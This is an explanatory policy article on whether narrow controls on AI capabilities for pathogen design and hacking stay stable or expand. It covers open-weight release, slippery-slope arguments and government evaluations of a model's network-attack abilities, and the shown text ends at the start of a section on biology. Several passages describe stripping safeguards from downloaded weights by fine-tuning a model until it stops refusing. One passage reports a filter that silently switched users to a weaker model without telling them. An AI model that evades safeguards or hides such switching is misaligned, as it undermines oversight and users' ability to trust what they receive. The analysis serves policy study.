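# Whether targeted AI capability controls are a stable compromise or a way station

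## What is a targeted AI capability control, and what would make one stable?

A targeted AI capability control is a rule that restricts one hazardous AI ability, or the models and data that supply it, and leaves everything else open. The usual candidates are designing pathogens and breaking into computer networks. For example, a government might forbid developers to publish models that can help someone redesign a virus, while universities, hospitals and rival firms could still download every other model. People who disagree about most of AI policy can sometimes agree on a rule like that, but they dispute whether it would stay narrow and whether it would do much good if it did.

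### Models, weights and release

Some AI models do one kind of work. A biological AI model, for example, learns mainly from protein or genome sequences, and scientists use it to predict or design biological molecules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The language models behind chatbots and coding agents are general-purpose. A rule on a biological model affects some laboratories, while a rule on a general-purpose model can affect everyone who uses it, whatever they use it for, because the knowledge that helps with a pathogen is mixed in with the knowledge that helps with a vaccine or a biology exam.

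Both kinds are usually neural networks, layers of simple processing units, and what a network has learned sits in its weights: the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training adjusts those numbers. For the largest models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, but the result is a set of files that anyone can copy. A developer that keeps the files and lets customers send in requests over the internet has released a closed model. A developer that posts them for download has released an open-weight model. (Many models that people call "open source" are open only in this sense, since the developer keeps back the training data and much of the code.)

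The developer of a closed model can put a filter in front of it, watch for abuse, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. These controls are separate from the weights, so someone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave out the filter. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because people can copy and share the files indefinitely. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't reverse that decision. They add that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify, so at the frontier the danger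 comes mostly from well-resourced actors. Still, a single such actor could strip out the safeguards and share the result.

All this limits how long any control that works only on closed models can remain effective. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Unless the rule also covers the release of open-weight models, a downloadable model may well be able to do whatever a company keeps behind a filter today within about a year.

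### Resilience and nonproliferation

One broad strategy, nonproliferation, is to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. The competing strategy, resilience, is to prevent and limit harm by strengthening society's defences, whoever has those capabilities.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, state the first fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to be transformative, like electricity or the internet, but to take decades to spread through the economy because organisations have to rebuild themselves around it. Their separate argument about misuse is that a model can lack the context to recognise it. An attacker who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password might scan social media, pick a target and ask a model for a persuasive email. None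 of these steps is malicious on its own, and a model that receives only the request for an email cannot tell phishing from marketing. A model that refused such requests would deny marketers a tool as well as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences downstream of the model, in email scanning, safer browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, the equivalent is screening attempts to buy the materials.

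Their objections to nonproliferation are partly practical. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule, so keeping restrictions effective would require ever harsher measures. They also think the strategy creates new dangers. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model becomes a flaw in thousands of products, much as worms spread across near-identical Windows machines in the 2000s. And a society that has relied on keeping the weights secret has few other defenses when they leak.

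Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the opposing argument that governments can monitor powerful AI if only a handful of actors control it. They grant that this might even be necessary if AI were on its way to superintelligence, meaning systems that far exceed human abilities and might escape human control. They reject the premise that AI is on this path, but still advise governments to pursue open model releases cautiously and be ready to change course.

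Bengio and colleagues list many resilience measures against a biological attack, including DNA order screening, early outbreak detection, quarantine and vaccine stockpiles, but report that there is little concrete evidence on how effective resilience measures are against AI-related harms. This lack of evidence weakens any plan to rely on resilience alone, but it does little to improve the prospects of nonproliferation, which depend on how long a capability can stay scarce.

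### Why a resilience-first strategy might admit exceptions

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that measures based on nonproliferation decrease resilience, but allows for "limited exceptions". The sentence doesn't name the exceptions, though plausible ones are easy to think of.

One reason for a targeted control is that defences take years to build, and delaying a capability by some months gives defenders a start. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, accept that limits on access might help in the short run. A second reason is that attackers may have the advantage in some fields. In computer security, the people who own a system can use the same bug-finding tools as attackers and patch what they find. In biology, Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage and that AI may tilt the balance further.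 The argument that openness helps defenders too is therefore weaker for pathogen design. Finally, resilience works only if there is something left to recover. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the blog Noahpinion about preparing for the automation of AI research, recommends that governments intervene only against activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and the same test would suit a targeted control.

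Resilience has always involved restrictions, such as DNA order screening, which limits what people can buy. The dispute is about where to place restrictions, and a targeted AI capability control moves them upstream, from the dangerous material to the AI that might help somebody use it.

A targeted control offers something to both security hawks and advocates of openness. The commentator Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that hawks find the AI revolution in its pure form untenable because it will empower the enemies of the state, while many others find the likeliest interventions almost as appalling. A narrow control gives hawks protection against the worst cases and officials who know how to test a model and enforce a rule. It gives advocates of openness a written limit that leaves research, competition and local use of everything else alone, and it deprives their opponents of the most frightening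 example. But hawks may see the control as a first step toward broader restrictions, while advocates of openness see it as the most that will be restricted.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work in AI policy, because they think a policy that helps if superintelligence arrives does harm if it doesn't, and vice versa. Nonproliferation might contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates the market. Open models make society more resilient, but they would be dangerous if superintelligence arrived. This is a good argument against a general compromise on open models. It seems weaker against an exception confined to one ability, as long as the exception stays that small, since the loss of a pathogen-design tool would do little to concentrate the AI market.

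### What a control can attach to

"Restrict pathogen design" is a goal, and an official has to turn it into a rule about something. There are five candidates.

- The model. A government can bar developers from posting the weights of any model with a given high-risk ability. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a catalogue of measures for restraining AI, includes limits on open release of this sort.
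- Its training data. A developer can remove harmful knowledge before training, for instance papers on how to make a virus more transmissible. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its update on technical safeguards, this may work better against complex behaviour, such as help with weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as offensive text. But the datasets are so large that nobody can be sure of having removed everything, and some knowledge is too useful to lose: a model that writes good code can also help with hacking.
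- A function. The developer leaves the model intact and runs a filter that blocks certain requests or answers, such as instructions for growing a pathogen.
- A user. Only people who have passed a check get the capability, as when a company opens its strongest hacking tools to verified security teams. This is managed access, and developers can grade it, with stronger functions for more trusted users.
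- A use. Anyone may have the model, but the licence or the law forbids some purposes. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models; Özcan and colleagues report allegations that they served Chinese military purposes anyway.

Publishing a model's weights affects these controls differently. A gap in the training data remains in every copy, although a determined owner can try to fill it with further training. Filters and user checks on the developer's servers don't apply to copies run elsewhere. A ban on a use remains law, but nobody is in a position to watch for breaches. Controls on functions and users therefore tend to need a control on release as well, which is one way a narrow rule can start to expand.

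### Three ways to be unstable

A control is stable if, after some years, it still covers roughly what it covered at the start and still hinders attackers. It can lose that stability in three ways.

A targeted control can gradually extend to things, people or purposes it did not first cover, which is usually called scope creep. This changes what kind of rule it is, as when officials extend a rule on virus-design models to every chatbot that knows some virology. Adding a newly discovered virus to a list of dangerous viruses is not scope creep, because it applies the original reason for the list to a new fact.

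A targeted control can remain in force while people evade it. Mostly they do so by substitution, where a would-be attacker switches from the restricted tool to an unrestricted one that does the same job. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a similar point about open-weight models in general, that closing access to them without other measures moves the security problem into spaces that are harder to see and govern.

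A government can also repeal a control. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The order was much broader than a targeted control, so it provides little evidence about narrow ones, but it does show that a rule made only by executive order can be short-lived.

People who call targeted controls a "way station" usually mean that narrow rules will widen into general control of AI, but such rules could also give way to no control at all. The same problem can lead to either outcome. Suppose attackers switch from a restricted biological model to an unrestricted chatbot. Officials who notice might extend the rule to cover the chatbot, or decide that the rule is pointless and consider repealing it. If they do neither, the rule stays in force and burdens honest researchers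 without stopping the attackers. It would look stable to anyone who checked only whether it was still law, so a useful definition of stability has to include whether the control works.

### Three tests for a boundary

Some boundaries ought to resist these pressures better than others. To compare them, the later sections use three tests, which are this reference's own:

1. The reason for the rule stops where the rule stops.
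2. Officials can tell which side of the line a case falls on.
3. The rule covers enough of the threat to be worth having.

A rule invites expansion if the reason for it also applies to things it doesn't cover, because anyone who accepted the rule has already accepted the argument for extending it. If the rule is vague, cautious officials apply it too broadly and clever lawyers find ways around it. If its coverage is poor, people switch to alternatives it doesn't cover, which leads to one of the outcomes described above.

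A speed limit of 30 miles an hour on a town street shows how the tests work. A radar gun measures whether a car is over the limit. Coverage is good, since the limit applies to nearly every vehicle on the street and a driver in a hurry cannot switch to an exempt one. But the reason for the limit does not single out 30. Faster cars hit harder and take longer to stop at any speed, so the same argument supports a limit of 20, and then of 10. Drivers' interest in getting places quickly keeps the limit from falling to walking pace. A ban on driving along the pavement does not depend on an opposing interest to stop it from expanding, because its reason, that people walk there, applies only to the pavement.

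So a rule can have a weak rationale and still last if enough people push back each time someone proposes to tighten it. A threshold on the computing power used to train a biological model is much like the speed limit, because both set a measurable number where risk rises with no obvious step. It is less clear whether enough people would resist lowering the threshold, as impatient drivers do with the speed limit, because few people outside biology would notice the change.

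## Why do advocates of openness expect narrow controls to spread?

Some advocates of openness could accept a ban on publishing virus-design models if they believed it would be the last. But they expect officials to soon find that the ban isn't working and seek a broader one.

### The case against extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan make this case in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a response to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their view that AI will change the job market slowly but does not extend it to AI's dangers. AI models develop abilities that even their developers did not foresee, and he concludes that governments may have to take extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He leaves the measures vague, so Kapoor and Narayanan supply their own definition.

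They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it has three features. It is precautionary, meaning it restricts people because of harm officials expect rather than harm that has happened. It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal government process, for instance by emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Voluntary pre-release testing of models, then only a rumoured executive order, ranks low on their scale.

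A control can be narrow and still count as fairly extraordinary, because none of the three marks depends on how much a rule covers. A statute against publishing virus-design models would have the first two marks, and the same ban imposed by executive order would have all three.

Their next step is a comparison with nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation there has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to get around. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck in AI, where rival states can match the best models within months. One might object that advanced chips are a bottleneck. They regard export controls on chips as a modest, ordinary measure, but one that does little to keep a dangerous ability scarce when people can download one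 capable model and rent another over the internet. (Biology does have physical bottlenecks, in materials, equipment and practical skill, but they are in the laboratory.)

*AI as Normal Technology* warned that such controls would have to grow harsher to stay effective, and the new essay describes which measures would follow. Suppose a government that wants to keep hacking ability scarce starts by asking companies to check users before giving them access to their best models. Within months an open-weight model can do the same job, so the government restricts open-weight models. People then get the ability through a rival company's paid service, so the government requires licenses for those services too. Kapoor and Narayanan think a state could quickly end up deciding what AI research anyone may publish. They also expect the process to extend beyond AI, since the next powerful digital technology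 will raise the same questions.

This reasoning depends on what the government wants. If it wants to give defenders a few months' head start, it expects the control to erode and can let it lapse when that time is up. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their prediction of ever more demanding measures applies to governments that try to keep advanced capabilities from becoming available at all. But a government that begins by seeking a delay can drift into trying to prevent access altogether, especially if it hasn't used the time to build defences.

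Advocates of openness think narrow controls are likely to spread in the United States because building resilience is harder than restricting a few AI companies. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to coordinate, and hospitals, schools and power companies to act. The executive branch can restrict the companies on its own, and doing so has the moral appeal of placing the burden on the firms that create the risk. Advocates therefore expect officials who can't build resilience to be tempted to add restrictions instead.

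Kapoor and Narayanan challenge anyone who proposes extraordinary measures to say where they would stop. They ask whether proponents would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries. If proponents can't answer, Kapoor and Narayanan think it reasonable to expect the proponents' demands to keep growing.

### Power, money and the market for open models

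*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the foreign-policy think tank the Stimson Center, focuses more on the immediate effects of controls than on where they lead. Mythos is an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to a fixed set of critical infrastructure companies, so they could repair their own systems first. The Stimson Center objects that such limits on access concentrate control of AI in a few companies and agencies and divert political attention and money from defence.

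The filters on Fable 5, the public version Anthropic released, support the first objection. They covered hacking, biology and chemistry, but also distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. At first Anthropic did not tell users when the distillation filter had switched them to a weaker model, and it apologised after researchers complained. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities, but a filter against it also protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors. A company that decides which requests are too dangerous can easily confuse danger to the public with danger to its business.

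The evidence about money is weaker. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency for 2027 while it tightened control of models. The proposed cut is bad for defence, but the controls didn't necessarily cause it, and the Center gives no figure for what they cost. Attention may be scarcer than money. Software maintainers already struggle with the reports they get, and finding flaws is useless if nobody patches them. The Center also concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, but objects that the precedent remains for less scrupulous people to use.

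Others defend open models on economic grounds. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, for the Wilson Center, Michael Frank argues that most of AI's value will come from applications, and that most applications will run on open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. One founder told him that open models had cut his personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing. Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, switched from one of Anthropic's closed models to an open one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Frank fears that lawmakers alarmed about weapons will license all models or ban open ones above some level of capability. He wants Congress to strengthen biosecurity controls directly.

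A couple of anecdotes can't show how much the economy would lose, and a start-up that answers customer emails has no use for pathogen design. Frank's argument therefore counts against a narrow control only if the control is likely to expand, or if officials write it as a capability threshold that applies to whole models.

### What makes it a slope argument

A person can object to a rule because it is bad or because of what it will lead to, and people who warn about AI controls often do both. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer separated these objections in "Slippery Slopes" (1985). David Mayo explains in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* that Schauer's slope argument involves two decisions. The "instant case" is the decision before us, which the speaker concedes is tolerable. The "danger case" is a later decision that the speaker finds intolerable and that the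 instant case makes more likely, though we can at least describe the two separately.

By this standard, most of the Stimson Center's arguments are not slope arguments, because they are about harm that access limits already do. Schauer also does not count arguments from excess breadth as slope arguments. These object that the reason for a decision already covers cases nobody wants it to cover. His example is a ban on publishing plans for a hydrogen bomb, justified by the danger that publication could pose to the public. That reason would equally justify a ban on arguing against seat belts. A ban on virus-design models with the same justification would have the same defect. It would need a narrower reason to pass the first of the three tests, that the reason for a rule should apply only to what the rule covers.

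But a narrower reason may not be enough. Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slope as any situation where a decision you find appealing materially increases the chance that other people will make one you oppose. Even if you see a good line between the two decisions, later voters, legislators and judges may draw it elsewhere. This also weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's challenge, because a proponent who says exactly where she would stop may not be in charge when the next proposal comes.

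Volokh's definition allows some rough arithmetic. Call the benefit of the narrow control *b* and the harm of the wider regime *h*. Let *p* be the probability of the wider regime if the narrow control passes, and *q* its probability if the control fails. The control is worth supporting when

*b* > (*p* − *q*) × *h*.

If the wider regime would do ten times as much harm as the narrow control does good, the control does more harm than good only if it raises the chance of that regime by more than ten percentage points. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but a critic has to show that the narrow control makes broad controls enough more likely to outweigh its benefits. Showing that broad controls are likely isn't enough, because they may be just as likely without the narrow one.

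### How one control could lead to another

Volokh thinks the phrase "slippery slope" obscures several different processes, and his simplest example is about cost. Suppose 20 per cent of voters oppose police cameras on street lamps, another 20 per cent would accept them only if the police wiped the tapes and used no face recognition, and 60 per cent want cameras with face recognition and an archive. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the people in the last two groups think any cameras cost too much. The full system gets 42 per cent and fails, while the limited version gets 56 per cent and passes. Once the cameras are up, their cost is no longer an objection, so the full system gets 60 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

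To enforce a rule on pathogen design, a government needs people who can test models, secure computers to test them on, and the legal power to see models before release. Once it has these, adding a test for hacking or political persuasion costs little. Managed access also produces a list of who uses which capability, and officials may find other uses for it. If controls spread this way, new hazards would be assigned to the existing office, and supporters would argue that it already has the staff and powers. Volokh notes that a government can deliberately keep expansion expensive, for instance by buying cameras that don't work with face recognition. A rough equivalent for AI would be an office of virologists that can demand only biological test results.

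Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction most closely matches what Volokh calls the enforcement-need slope. Some people would prefer marijuana to stay legal, but once it is banned, they would rather see the ban strictly enforced than widely ignored. In Volokh's hypothetical electorate, a change needs 55 per cent of the vote. A strict ban would get only 50 per cent at first, but a lightly enforced ban passes with 60 per cent. Strict enforcement then also gets 60 per cent, because the people who most dislike lawbreaking have switched to supporting it.

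Substitution could lead legislators to broaden an AI control. A legislator who thought a ban on virus-design models slightly unwise might still think it absurd to leave the ban in place while a free chatbot does the same work, and so vote to include the chatbot. A proposal that follows news of evasion, and that its supporters describe as closing a loophole, would be evidence for this mechanism, while repeal after evasion would be evidence against it.

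Unequal treatment can also lead controls to spread. Volokh imagines voters who oppose school vouchers but would rather extend them to religious schools than see the state discriminate. An academic biologist might reason similarly about a rule that stops her publishing a small protein model while a large company sells a general-purpose model with the same ability. She would prefer no rule, but if there must be one, she wants it to bind the company too. People under the control would then lobby to extend it to others rather than to repeal it.

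A law can also change what people believe. Someone who knows nothing about peyote may reasonably infer that it is dangerous because Congress banned it. Volokh expects this effect to be largest when people have no strong views, the subject looks complicated and they trust the institution that made the law. The first two conditions fit biological AI models very well. Whether the effect extends to other controls depends largely on which reason people remember. They might take a camera that photographs drivers who run red lights to mean that police may photograph offenders, or that police may record everyone in public. Likewise, they might conclude from a ban on virus-design models that publishing a virus-design tool is reckless, or that publishing any powerful model is a privilege the state may withdraw. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing opinion polls from before and after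 the ban, and by checking whether sponsors of later bills cite it as proof that open models in general are unsafe.

A control can shift political power without changing anyone's mind. Volokh supposes that half the public own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half favour it by 75 to 25. The ban loses, with 47.5 per cent support. If costly training classes then discourage new buyers until only 40 per cent own guns, it wins with 53 per cent. An AI control could similarly shrink the group that builds and uses open models, while creating agency staff, testing contractors and closed-model companies that gain from more regulation. Lobbying records and budget requests would show this shift. But a control confined to pathogen design would put few open-model companies out of business. By Frank's own account, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and nearly every start-up building AI applications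 support open models, so a large constituency would have reason to resist the next step. A narrow control might still encourage opponents of openness by making its lobby look beatable, a separate mechanism that Volokh calls political momentum.

Small steps are the easiest to overlook. Most people don't much care whether a state bans .50-calibre rifles, because hardly anyone owns one, and journalists don't want to write about the sixth change in a series. Officials who had set a computing threshold for biological models could halve it, then add a new class of model, then shorten the list of exempt institutions. Evidence of this pattern would be a series of amendments that drew few comments but would have failed if proposed together.

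### What remains after a crisis

According to Econlib's summary of *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the First World War, the Depression and the Second World War. After each crisis it gave up much of its new power but never returned to its former size, which Higgs called a ratchet effect. According to Econlib, surveillance after the attacks of September 2001 and financial regulation after the banking crisis followed the same pattern.

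The ratchet has two parts. Bureaus and budgets outlive the emergency, and so do new ideas about what government is for, a point the Mercatus Center stresses in its account of Higgs's work. Those ideas can make the next control easier to impose. *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review of Higgs's book, gives the example of wage and price controls, which people accept more readily the second time because they have lived under them before.

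Higgs's theory would naturally apply to an AI control that a government adopts in alarm after a frightening model or an attack. It predicts that once defences have caught up, officials will relax the control but keep the testing office and some of its powers. This is better evidence that controls persist than that they spread, since a narrow rule can stay in place without widening. The growth of government also has many possible causes. According to the Independent Institute, the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures, but that figure doesn't show how much of the growth society would have chosen without the crises.

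### Reasons to take the first step anyway

Many first steps do not lead to broader controls. Democracies have police forces, and most have not become police states. Kapoor and Narayanan's own cautionary examples, encryption software and bomb-making instructions, ended with narrower rules than officials had wanted. Examples of expansion are also easy to find. Volokh cites the US peacetime income tax, whose top rate was 2 per cent when it began in the 1890s and 91 per cent by the 1950s. He adds that it is often hard to tell whether the first step caused the last, and he calls for studies of slippery slopes that seemed likely but never happened. Without such studies, nobody knows how often narrow rules spread.

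A more philosophical reply is that a society able to stop now will be able to stop later, so it can safely take a good first step. Volokh answers that the majority may still be able to stop but no longer want to, as the camera example shows. A slope is therefore possible, but whoever alleges one has to name the mechanism. Volokh himself thinks that slippery slope warnings without one deserve their bad reputation. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, claim only that accepting one argument makes accepting a later one more likely, not inevitable or even highly likely.

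If a ban on virus-design models would prevent some attacks, people who block it for fear of broader controls lose that protection, a loss Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency. Blocking it may also lead to the broader controls they fear. Volokh says of gun control that an angry public that has seen nothing done may demand much more. Similarly, after an AI-assisted attack with no narrow rule in place, a legislature might restrict all open models. If that risk is high enough to make *q* larger than *p* in the formula above, an advocate of openness ought to support the narrow rule for the sake of openness. No one knows whether *q* is that large, and people who warn about slippery slopes rarely estimate it.

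Someone can take slippery slopes seriously without opposing every first step. Volokh (2005) examined whether recognising same-sex marriage might make the recognition of polygamy more likely, and still supported same-sex marriage.

### Which mechanisms survive

The argument that enforcing a narrow control will require broader ones holds up best against these replies. It specifies a mechanism, and one of its conditions is already met, because open-weight models follow the frontier closely enough to erode any control on closed ones. The risk is greatest for a control that is meant to last. It also seems plausible that a first control would make later ones cheaper, but only if the office that runs it has general powers and skills, which a legislature can decide in advance. Expansion by small steps is a real risk wherever officials can change a threshold or add to a list without a vote.

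It is harder to judge whether narrow controls spread by changing attitudes. If the public turns against open models after a narrow ban, the ban may have persuaded them, or they may have read about an attack. A control on pathogen design seems likely to shift political power only a little. A control on hacking seems likely to shift it more, because the restricted models are also the most valuable commercial products and their makers gain directly when rivals have to stay out of the market.

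The enforcement and equality slopes both depend on whether an unrestricted model can substitute for a restricted one. If a chatbot can't do what a restricted biological model does, an attacker gains nothing by switching to it, and a biologist who is barred from publishing has less reason to complain that the chatbot company is allowed to. If it can, both pressures begin as soon as the rule takes effect.

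## Why do advocates of nonproliferation say narrow controls miss the main threat?

Advocates of nonproliferation think general-purpose models can already substitute for virus-design models and now pose much of the danger themselves. A rule that covers only virus-design models, they argue, would leave most of the threat in place.

### Build, copy or rent

The fullest statement of their case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call the challenges of AI "far too broad, and far too serious, for piecemeal measures", and they borrow their strategy from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Great powers would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening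 to sabotage each other's projects. Nonproliferation would keep capable AI from terrorists and small pariah states, which are less predictable. The plan therefore requires both China and the United States to keep capable AI away from terrorist groups, but it doesn't require anyone to keep it away from China.

Hendrycks and colleagues would limit access to a technology only if it favours attackers and the damage could grow into a catastrophe. They would widely share technologies that help defenders more than attackers. They put engineered pathogens in the restricted group because a virus goes on copying itself while researchers look for a cure. They also include attacks on critical infrastructure. Unlike a browser such as Chrome, which gets frequent updates, a water plant may run unpatched software for years because it can't shut down or because the software's maker has gone out of business.

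An advocate of openness who accepts exceptions for the worst cases could agree with most of this but would disagree about what to restrict. Someone who wants a dangerous AI capability can build a model, get a copy of one, or use one that a company runs for its customers, and the paper offers a way to restrict each of these routes.

Compute security makes it harder to build a highly capable model. Governments would treat advanced chips much like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence identifying the chips and their buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer said. The chips could also report their location and shut down in unauthorised countries. Hendrycks and colleagues justify the focus on chips by citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests.

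Information security makes it harder to get a copy of a model's weights. Companies would vet their staff and give only a few of them access to the weights. The paper does not recommend trying to keep the weights from a superpower's spies, because that would take years and drive away foreign researchers. It treats publication as the greater concern and proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

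The remaining measure, AI security, applies to models that companies run themselves. Developers would train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who need more access than the public gets. Governments would test these safeguards. The law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause large-scale harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to licensing because good practice can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

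The proposed ban on publishing AI models with expert-level virology skills is a targeted capability control, since it concerns one ability, but it applies to any kind of model that has that ability. According to the same paper, some leading AI systems without safeguards already outperformed experts on numerous virology tests in 2025. These were general-purpose systems, so the ban would have covered general-purpose models from the start.

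### When a chatbot replaces the tool, and when it operates it

Advocates of nonproliferation object to narrower rules on the grounds of coverage, the third test. If a chatbot can do the work of a restricted biological AI model, an attacker can use the chatbot instead. If he lacks the skill to run a biological model, a general-purpose model may be able to run it for him.

Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, described how a general-purpose AI system might operate biological tools for a user. It would take a request in plain language, choose and program a suitable tool, translate the results back, and write a laboratory protocol or even direct automated equipment. When Halstead wrote, such systems were too immature to make a novice capable. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, have since found that agents,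 meaning language models that can operate other software, manage the initial interactions with biological tools. They think this could reduce the expertise a user needs. Starting up a tool is still far short of getting a working design from it, and they recommend testing whether agents can also design things.

A narrow control on biological models achieves little if a chatbot can replace them. If the chatbot only operates them, attackers still need them, so the control stops both experts who would have used them directly and novices who would have used them through a chatbot. Better agents would then strengthen the argument for the control, because they would put biological models within reach of more people.

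An attacker may already have the tool that a control is meant to restrict. Halstead reports that the vast majority of leading biological tools are open source, so a new control would mostly affect tools that developers have not yet released.

### More attackers or worse attacks

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of danger, and much of the disagreement about narrow tools goes back to that distinction. Language models may let more people cause harm, because they answer questions and help when an experiment goes wrong. Biological AI models, which Sandbrink calls biological design tools, may make the worst possible harm more severe, because they help skilled people make something new.

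Sandbrink supports the first half with two historical cases. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. Its lead researcher had a doctorate in virology and still failed, most likely because he lacked practical know-how that written protocols leave out. Sandbrink thinks an AI laboratory assistant might have helped him. Language models could also lead more people to try by making a weapon look achievable. Al-Qaeda took a serious interest in anthrax only after the US government commented publicly on the risk of bioterrorism.

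The second half is more speculative. Some biologists think that natural pathogens face a trade-off between how easily they spread and how much they harm their host. Design tools might let a skilled group escape this trade-off. They might also make biological weapons more predictable, and so more attractive to states, which have generally found them too unreliable to use. In 2023 Sandbrink thought these dangers were mostly still to come. He expected the greatest danger from the combination of biological models, which would raise the maximum possible harm, and language models, which would let many more people cause it.

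People can accept all of this and still disagree about how much narrow tools matter. Suppose language models would enable 1,000 people to kill 100 each, and biological models would enable 10 people to kill a million each. If everyone is equally likely to attack, the group of 10 is a hundred times more dangerous. But those 10 would have to be accomplished scientists. If each is 10,000 times less likely to attack than a member of the larger group, the larger group is a hundred times more dangerous. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities.

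People who want AI to stay open have another reason to focus on tools that raise the ceiling on harm, because these tools have few users and restricting them would take little away from the public. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about the number of attackers. They too cite Aum Shinrikyo, and imagine a similar group with step-by-step guidance from AI.

Sandbrink's recommendations fit poorly with restricting only the narrow tools, because he thinks access controls suit language models better than biological models. The people whom language models would help most are unskilled and probably can't get around the controls, and only a few companies can train the best language models. Biological models come from many academic groups, and the people able to misuse them are skilled, well connected and often entitled to use them anyway. Sandbrink would still explore restricting some biological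 models, partly because language models will make them easier to use. But he expects intelligence work to help more against sophisticated attackers, and making biological weapons unattractive to help more against states.

His case for controlling language models depends on developers keeping the weights private. He noted as early as 2023 that open-source alternatives were often only a few months behind.

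### Hacking has no narrow tool to restrict

The coverage objection is very strong for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected companies through Project Glasswing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In one, the model must find a weakness in a small target system and use it to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level versions, which no model could do before April 2025.

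The other test is a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026. The newer version also took over a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, so more than one company had a model with this ability.

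The simulations were easier than many real attacks. The networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The testers had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody has given it access, but that it can't tell from these tests whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

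Mythos and GPT-5.5 are general-purpose models, and their hacking ability seems to come from being good with software. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For ordinary software engineering, figures from the research group METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. One would expect such similar rates if both kinds of task depended on the same skill, though they don't prove it. If so, there would be no separate hacking model to restrict, and a narrow rule would have to restrict either a function of a general-purpose model or who may use it.

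### Biology on the screen and at the bench

The evidence about biology is more divided, because general-purpose models have helped novices much more with questions than with laboratory work.

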